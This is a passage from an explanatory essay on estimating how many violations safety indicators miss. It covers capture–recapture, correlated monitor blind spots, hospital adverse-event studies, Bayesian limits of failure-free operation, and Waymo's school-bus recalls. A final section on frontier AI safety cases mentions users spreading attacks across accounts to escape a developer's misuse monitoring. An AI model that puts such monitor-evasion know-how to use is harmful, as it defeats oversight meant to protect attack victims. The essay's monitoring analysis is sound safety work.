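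Estimating how many paths exist in total is harder. A formula that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice gives a total of about 6,370 after 12 hours, but only about 5,200 after 24. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The fuzzer also adapts its inputs to what it finds, so they are not independent draws. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that tests would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but they reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were within one percentage point. All these results cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to test how far engineers can trust estimates of the total.

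The same idea is useful in road safety. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when no component has failed, requires developers to show that the "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios" is acceptable, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). However, published Good–Turing estimates for driving scenarios are hard to find. A low estimate may also be too expensive to reach. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail, developers may be unable to afford to discover enough of the unknown ones.

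*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data. With $\tau = 5$, it reports a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for wrist-sensor recordings and for 275 hospital admissions.

This result is weak evidence about unseen situations, because the calculation used each situation's observed frequency as its probability instead of using the Good–Turing estimate. Everything unseen therefore got a probability of zero. With $\tau = 1$, this method would always give a blind-spot mass of 0%, however much was missing. The result also depends on how finely situations are divided. In a public dataset of two people's movements, adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 78 situations. The recordings in that dataset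 are also not independent, because each lasts five seconds and starts 2.5 seconds after the one before, so neighbours share half their data.

### Comparing two sources of violations

An operator needs a second source to learn about violations that its indicators never record. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they use a technique called capture–recapture. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many fish in a new catch have marks.

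Suppose the indicators find 40 violations in a month. Reviewers who know nothing of the alarms watch a sample of trip recordings and find 30 violations, of which 12 are among the 40. The indicators caught 12 of the reviewers' 30, so their estimated coverage is 40%. If 40 violations are 40% of the total, the total is

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

Together, the indicators and reviewers found 58 different violations, so both missed about 42. The estimate is rough because the reviewers found only 30. A 95% confidence interval for the coverage is about 23% to 59%.

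The calculation assumes that both sources cover the same set of violations, that every recorded violation is real, and that reviewers can tell when two records describe the same violation. It also assumes that the sources are independent, so that a violation's being found by one does not change its chance of being found by the other.

Shared blind spots make the coverage estimate too high. Suppose there were 200 violations, and in half of them glare hid the bus's signals from both the vehicle's software and the reviewers watching its recordings. If the indicators catch 40% of the other 100 and the reviewers catch 30%, the operator gets the same counts as before (40, 30 and 12). The estimated coverage is still 40%, but the true coverage is 20%, and the operator can't detect the error from the counts. In general, if a share $b$ of violations is invisible to both sources, the true coverage is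 $1-b$ times the estimate.

Sources that look for different things have the opposite effect. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five ways of finding adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer from medical care. The methods, which included patient surveys and pharmacist reports, found 68 events, and no event was found by more than one method. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero and give no finite total.

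### Monitors that find the same violations difficult

Like the two reactor protection systems, two monitors can find the same cases difficult, so multiplying their miss rates gives too low a figure. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the size of the error in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and their result applies equally to monitors. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a monitor from a randomly chosen team misses violation $x$. Two teams working separately both miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all violations gives

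$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is the part that multiplication leaves out. It is zero only if all violations are equally difficult.

Suppose glare hides the signals in 5% of violations and every monitor misses these, while each monitor has a 1 in 19 chance of missing any other violation. Each monitor then misses 10% in all. The share that both miss is

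$$5\% + 95\% \times \left(\tfrac{1}{19}\right)^2 \approx 5.3\%,$$

rather than the 1% that multiplication would give.

Capture–recapture would hide this problem. If two monitors each find 900 of 1,000 violations, and about 853 of those are found by both, then together they have found 947. Capture–recapture estimates the total as $900 \times 900 / 853$, or about 950. The operator would conclude that three violations had escaped both monitors, when 53 had.

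Giving two monitors different sensors can lower their joint miss rate. Each monitor then has its own $\theta$, and the joint miss rate is the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the two $\theta$ functions. If violations that are difficult for one monitor tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would jointly miss less than 1%.

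### A measured case from hospitals

Hospitals can measure the gap directly, because a patient's record often contains evidence of harm that nobody reported. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three detection methods on the same 795 records of adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004.

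| Method | How it works | Events found | Share of affected patients detected at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | Trained staff search the record for signs such as an antidote or abnormal test result, and a doctor confirms the harm | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | Software checks the codes entered at discharge | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reporting | Staff report what they notice | 4 | 0% |

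For the last column, a separate team reviewed all the information that one of the hospitals held on its study patients, including their earlier health records. The three counts add up to the total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In both cases, the counts can't be used for capture–recapture.

These hospitals had invested heavily in safety and won outside recognition for it, yet their voluntary reports captured none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories, which include deaths. The Global Trigger Tool also misses harm that nobody documented, and Classen and colleagues note that direct observation finds more. The institute that developed the tool partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute.

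Other researchers found similar gaps. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, searched staff reports, patient complaints and legal claims for 498 adverse events that reviewers had found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals. They found 18, or 3.6%. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, found 271 events in a sample of records from a Swedish hospital. Only 17 of these, or 6.3%, were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that puts the figure at about 4%.

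The Swedish system received almost 25,000 reports in the four years of the study, while scaling up the sample suggests about 36,000 adverse events. The ratio of these totals, about 70%, overstates coverage because many reports concerned near misses and other incidents, and few matched the events in the sample.

The Dutch counts show how unreliable capture–recapture is when the overlap is small. Staff had reported 10 of the 18 events and patients had complained about 9, with one event in common. This gives an estimated total of 90, but the records contained 498. The estimate may be low because staff and patients tended to miss the same events, or it may be low by chance, since even independent sources would share at least one event about 17% of the time.

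A larger overlap between two searches gives a steadier estimate, but the estimate still leaves out events that neither search could find. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, had two teams search the same 350 orthopaedic records with different methods. Before the teams reviewed each other's findings, one had found 151 adverse events and the other 99. If the final total of 160 includes everything they had found by then, both teams had found 90 of the same events, and the estimated total is about 166. This figure is approximate because the paper's counts for different stages don't quite agree. It also leaves out any harm that nobody recorded, because both teams read the same records.

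HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff had not thought another 61% of events were reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) included other surveillance systems as well. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they captured another 16%. Coverage was therefore between 35% and 51%. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, so more diligent reporting would not have captured them unless the hospitals had also changed their definition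 of harm.

Most of these figures measure whether people choose to report something, a choice that fatigue and fear of blame can affect. Neither affects software. The Patient Safety Indicators are a closer parallel to a vehicle's indicators because software calculates them from data the hospital already collects. At the hospital with the full review, they detected about one in 17 affected patients.

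### What operation without failures can show

An operator may have no failures to count. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much a period without failures can raise confidence that failures are extremely rare.

Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats every rate as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, each rate has a weight of $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of getting through another $s$ hours without one is

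$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore one half. On this basis, after a billion hours without an accident, the chance of a second billion without one would still be only one half.

An assessor who knows more about the system can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that knowledge. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft will have one accident per billion hours, and believes the rate is otherwise one per 100,000 hours. A thousand hours without an accident raise this confidence only to 90.1%. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Strigini recalled an aviation example in which the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to what one could claim without it.

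The discussion began with a calculation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had found that 100 test vehicles driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles required for one safety claim. Derek Jones, another participant, objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that a regulator has to decide whether to allow large numbers of vehicles on the road before they have driven those miles. He compared this to approving airliners. Most large types have turned out to be safe, but when a new type comes up for approval, it is hard to tell whether it is one of the rare exceptions.

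Assessors often cannot state a complete set of prior probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only a few beliefs, and then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most $r$, and the assessor has confidence $q$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, which is lower than $r$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $q$ and otherwise just above $r$. After $t$ hours without a failure, the assessor can be confident that the system meets the target to the extent of

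$$\frac{q\,e^{-\varepsilon t}}{q\,e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-q)\,e^{-rt}}.$$

An operator with no prior beliefs about the failure rate needs about 300 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once per 100 million hours on average.

| The assessor's prior belief | Hours without failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that the rate is ten times better than the target | about 83 million |
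| 50% sure that the rate is ten times better than the target | about 327 million |
| 90% sure that the rate meets the target, and nothing more | no number is enough |

In the last row, the worst case puts the rate either exactly at the target or just above it. Failure-free operation is equally likely in both cases, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90%. Strigini likewise says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand. Denney and Pai mention conservative Bayesian inference as a possible addition to their method but have not yet explored it.

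All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini agreed with Koopman that this assumption is usually wrong but thought the calculations were still worth doing. If the evidence is too weak to support a claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

The calculations also assume that someone would notice and record every failure. If only a share $c$ of failures reaches the record, each hour of operation counts as $c$ hours. At 40% coverage, the 83 million hours in the table rise to about 208 million. The value of $c$ is probably close to 1 for serious crashes. It may be zero for vehicles that drive past a stopped school bus with no one near, in which case the record would show none of these failures, however often they happened.

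## Choosing and revising indicators during operation

Operators cannot wait for complete coverage before putting vehicles on the road, but they can keep looking for violations that their indicators miss and add indicators to catch them. Ratiu and colleagues favour this approach even though they doubt that any set of indicators is sufficient. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, also describe monitoring as a process that evolves throughout the life of a project.

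The coverage that revision can reach depends on which missed violations the operator discovers. In the school-bus example, 200 of the 1,000 violations involve signals hidden from the vehicle's sensors. If the operator learns of all the other kinds of violation and adds a perfect indicator for each, coverage rises to 80%. Further years of operation won't raise it unless someone finds out about the hidden signals.

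### Challenging each part of the safety case

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy object that engineers often choose what to monitor by judgement alone, or because the data happen to be available. They start from the safety case instead and look for ways in which events during operation could undermine it:

1. Take one element of the argument, such as a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence, and write a challenge claim against it.
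2. Name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge.
3. Decide what to monitor in order to find that counter-evidence, and by what criterion to judge it.
4. Set a trigger, which is the point at which the counter-evidence counts as present.

Ratiu and colleagues used the first step to write their challenge claims about indicators.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy apply the method to the part of an automated vehicle that detects objects. They list nine items of counter-evidence, including these five:

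| Element of the safety case | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in operation | Pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% more than in tests |
| The tests cover the conditions of operation | Conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images unlike those in the tests |
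| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone has changed the vehicle | New sensors, processors and other physical changes | Notice of a modification |
| The design has no hazardous errors | Users have found problems with the software | Software errors discovered during operation | Notice of an error in object detection |
| Sound development ensures that the requirement can be met | The software has changed since deployment | Version number of the running software | A version nobody has approved |

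The first trigger is an early warning. In the example, the software performed much better in tests than required, so it could have 10% more misses and still meet the requirement. But the extra misses would suggest that something in the tests or the design evidence was wrong.

Chance could also set off this trigger. Suppose tests found two missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, which puts the trigger at 2.2 per 1,000 miles. Even if nothing has changed, three or more misses will occur in about 32% of 1,000-mile periods. Over a million miles, the expected number of misses is 2,000, and the count would almost never exceed 2,200 by chance alone. Engineers should therefore combine many vehicles' miles before they compare the rates.

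Getting the count is harder, because missed pedestrians, like missed cones, usually leave no record. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept manual procedures as monitors, which would allow people to review recordings for missed pedestrians, but do not describe how an operator would do this.

When a trigger goes off, engineers work out which branches of the safety case it affects. They may write a rebuttal, for example that other sensors detected the pedestrians, and add it to the argument. If they have no rebuttal, they must act, perhaps by lowering the vehicle's speed, keeping it out of certain places or grounding the fleet. Written rebuttals let other people check the reasoning. The operators at South Texas in effect rebutted their display when they decided it was inaccurate. If they had been required to justify this in writing, they might have realized that they had no evidence for it.

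The monitor in the last row of the table covers only part of the challenge behind it. The challenge is that the software has changed, but the trigger only detects versions that nobody has approved. It does not fire if an approved update introduces a fault.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy argue that linking each monitor to the safety case helps engineers justify that their monitoring is sufficient. These links help with claim coverage but not violation coverage. Engineers also write the challenges by considering events that could "foreseeably occur", although a broad measure such as missed pedestrians would also respond to many unforeseen causes. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave testing the effectiveness of the resulting monitors to future work.

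### Indicators for design assumptions

In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents happen because an assumption the designers made was wrong or stopped being true. She therefore recommends that engineers write down their assumptions during hazard analysis and, for each important one, record how and when to check it and what to do if it fails.

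Leveson takes two further ideas from a planning method developed at RAND. Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. Suppose the designers of a robotaxi assume that a remote assistant can tell from the video whether a school bus has its signals on. A shaping action would be to improve the video. A hedging action would be to keep the vehicle stopped whenever the assistant's answer conflicts with the vehicle's sensors. A leading indicator could be the number of wrong answers a second person finds in a weekly sample, including those that caused no violation.

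Many assumptions also appear in the safety case, so the two methods will often produce the same indicators. Leveson's method is better for assumptions about staffing, training and management, which engineers may leave out of an argument about a vehicle's software. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method makes it easier to see which claim is in doubt when an alarm sounds. Leveson also warns against ignoring assumptions that seem unlikely to fail, because people judge such likelihoods poorly. But both methods need someone to think of the assumption or challenge first, and neither measures how many have been missed.

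### Counting surprises

Koopman suggests using the rate at which new problems turn up to estimate what is missing. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements, or something in the environment that the developers did not know was there. If they knew what the software should do but built it wrongly, the problem is an ordinary defect. Analysts therefore have to examine each incident before counting it as a surprise. A count of disengagements, when a safety driver takes over or the software gives up, is a different metric because disengagements have many causes.

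The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. They plot the number of bugs found each week, fit a curve and extend it. Many such models exist, each with its own assumptions. Koopman relies on the simpler rule that surprises will probably be rare in the near future if they have been rare lately. If they become more frequent, either the vehicle has become worse at handling the unknown or its surroundings have changed.

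Developers could tell from the trend which of the two towns described earlier was more like theirs. If they fixed each kind of problem they saw, after 1,000 trips surprises would have almost stopped in the town with ten kinds of problem, but would be nearly as common as before in the town with 10,000 kinds.

However, the rate also depends on how many trips people review. If reviewers watch 1,000 trips one month and find 20 surprises, then watch 500 the next month and find 10, the monthly count halves even though nothing has improved. Dividing by the number of trips reviewed corrects for this, but not for surprises that reviewers cannot recognise in a recording. Koopman recommends investigating near misses and unexpected behaviour even when they seem harmless, because people tend to dismiss surprises that do no immediate damage.

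### Indicators that watch other indicators

To look for evidence that their challenge claims are true, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-indicators. The most important one raises an alarm when a loss occurs without any lower-level alarm. Others respond to the following:

- An indicator high in the tree raises an alarm, but none below it has done so.
- An indicator raises new alarms before engineers have finished analysing its earlier ones.
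- Engineers cannot find the cause of an alarm.
- The same alarm returns after engineers have made a fix or restricted where the vehicle drives.
- Engineers have updated the lower indicators, but alarms higher in the tree still come as a surprise.

Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate contingency action when alarms arrive faster than engineers can analyse them, and for tighter restrictions and possibly grounding the fleet when alarms continue despite restrictions. They describe the set as incomplete and have not yet validated it.

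Like the pressure gauge, the meta-indicator for losses needs no list of causes, but it may take a long time to respond. Suppose the two school-bus indicators miss 290 violations a year, and one missed violation in 1,000 ends in a collision. The meta-indicator then has about a 25% chance of raising an alarm in any one year. It would take more than ten years for the chance of an alarm to reach 95%, and by then the indicators would have missed about 3,000 violations.

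An operator can shorten the wait by basing an indicator high in the tree on events more common than collisions, such as traffic violations. If that indicator raised an alarm and none below it did, the operator would learn of a gap before anyone was hurt. But this works only if the violation is recorded. If a vehicle drives past a bus without detecting its signals and harms nobody, there may be no alarm at any level. Another layer of meta-indicators would use the same records and have the same gap, so the operator needs another source of observations.

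### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Bus cameras provided such observations of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The first case to attract federal attention came from a television report. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

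Waymo's account resembles the case in the school-bus example where the signals are hidden. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the vehicle's angle. It also said the vehicle drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children.

Austin's school district had better records. In 2016 it had installed cameras on all its buses to film drivers who pass an extended stop arm (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Between the start of the school year and late November, the cameras recorded 19 passes by Waymo vehicles. During one pass, a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped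 school buses* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the vehicle drove on.

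A trigger for unapproved software would have missed this fault, because the fault came with a regular release. It probably wouldn't count as a surprise in Koopman's sense either, since everyone knew that vehicles must stop for school buses. A more useful challenge would have been that *a change to the prediction software alters the vehicle's behaviour around buses*, with school-bus tests run after every such change. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Waymo may have run tests that did not reveal the problem.

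Waymo has not published its internal indicators, so outsiders cannot tell whether those indicators detected these passes. The recall report contains some evidence that the company was monitoring them. Waymo wrote that it found the first event it links to the fault "through field monitoring". That event also took place on 22 September, but Waymo did not say whether it was the one in Atlanta or what field monitoring includes. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which vehicles passed buses with extended stop arms and identified the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

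On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue one, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault and pointed out that the vehicles could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

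The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by 14 November or shortly afterwards. At least seven of these therefore had another cause, did not lead to a citation, or had not been traced to this fault. If some had another cause, the fix might not have removed it.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the vehicles better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The district disagreed that the problem was solved. It reported a 20th citation as of 1 December and said Waymo had refused to suspend service while students were getting on and off buses (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

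School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, though *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23. These numbers show that violations continued, but they are too small to show whether the fix helped. If Austin's schools were open for about 13 weeks before the count reached 19 and about five weeks between then and mid-January, the cameras would have recorded about seven more passes at the earlier rate. They recorded four or five. Even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

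One of the later violations happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop.

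Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The software had stopped correctly and sent the remote assistant the right question, so the November fix may have been irrelevant to this violation. The false assumption was that the assistant would answer correctly. The NTSB, whose investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No".

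Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was considering had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But most of the passes in the district's mid-January count had happened before the fix, so NHTSA must have included later incidents or used a different set. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

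NHTSA's inquiry addresses the same question as the meta-indicator for an alarm that returns after a fix. The operator could have asked it as early as the 20th citation, about two weeks after the last vehicle received the update.

Other problems appeared in the meantime. In May 2026, Waymo reported that its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Two more recalls followed (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerned vehicles that drove into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a remedy. The other followed a collision involving a vehicle that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

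The collision after the officer's directions may have been a surprise in Koopman's sense, because designers could easily overlook such a sequence. The flooded-lane incident looks more like a failure to meet a known requirement, since the vehicle detected the possible flood and slowed down. Three recalls are too few to estimate a trend, and the growth of Waymo's fleet would make any trend harder to interpret. To calculate a surprise rate, an analyst would need the miles driven and all the incidents, including those too minor for a recall.

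### What cameras on the buses add

A camera on the bus films a passing vehicle whether or not that vehicle has recognised the bus, so it can record all three kinds of violation that the near-collision indicator misses in the school-bus example. An operator could use citations based on these cameras as the high-level indicator of traffic violations that the meta-indicators require.

The incident of 12 January shows why the cameras' independence matters. After the remote assistant answered, the vehicle's record listed the bus as having no active signals. An indicator that relied on this answer would count the pass as permitted, but the cameras on the bus showed its stop arms extended.

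The cameras film only around buses that have them, and NHTSA first learned of the Atlanta case through a television station. The footage cannot show whether the vehicle failed to recognise the bus, misjudged the situation or received a wrong answer, so engineers still need the vehicle's data to find the cause. It also arrives too late to prevent the violation it shows. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March 2026 is good evidence about places where cameras cover most buses, but much weaker evidence about places without them.

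In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident and how it monitors whether its vehicles obey signals on buses. The answers would show how much the outside cameras add. If they show which of Austin's recorded passes Waymo had already found on its own, an analyst could use capture–recapture to estimate the coverage of Waymo's monitoring. The comparison would be fair only if Waymo had searched without using the district's reports.

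The agency also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can check whether Waymo's vehicles pass buses less often than human drivers do. According to Blad, Peña has mentioned thousands of encounters a week nationwide. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so the comparison with people may favour Waymo. A vehicle could meet the claim that *the vehicle passes school buses less often than human drivers do* and still violate the claim that *the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus with active signals*. The operator has to decide which claim belongs in the safety case before anyone can choose an indicator for it.

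### Rules on monitoring vehicles in service

American rules do not require companies to report every violation of this kind. A standing order from NHTSA requires them to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, but they would not normally have to report a vehicle that passes a school bus without touching anyone. In its questions to Waymo, the agency asked separately about incidents not reportable under the order, and requested video from before and after each possible traffic violation. Manufacturers must also file a report once they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect, which is how Waymo's account of the August release became public.

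The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. These occurrences include more than crashes, but a manufacturer can report only those it learns about.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard, gives more detail on revising indicators. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it requires developers to consider whether their indicators need updating whenever they assess the safety effects of a software update. It also strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with what lagging metrics later show, and recalibrating the leading ones. For school buses, a developer could check each citation against the alarms that came before it.

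### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, adapts these methods to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It proposes software that connects the claims in a model's safety case to SPIs and to a version of the argument that a computer can partly check. When new evidence conflicts with a claim, developers can see which parts of the argument they need to revise. The paper demonstrates this on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities, meaning a model's ability to help someone attack computer systems.

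AI developers have the same difficulty finding out about misses. Suppose the claim is that *the model gives attackers no significant help*, and the indicator counts attacks that the developer traces to its users. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts may never appear in that count. The victims or the security companies that investigate the attack might notice signs that a model was involved, and their reports would then serve the same purpose as the bus cameras. Cârlan and colleagues still consider it important to get the initial argument right, particularly for severe risks. A developer who learns of a gap only after a severe attack can improve the indicators only after the harm has happened.
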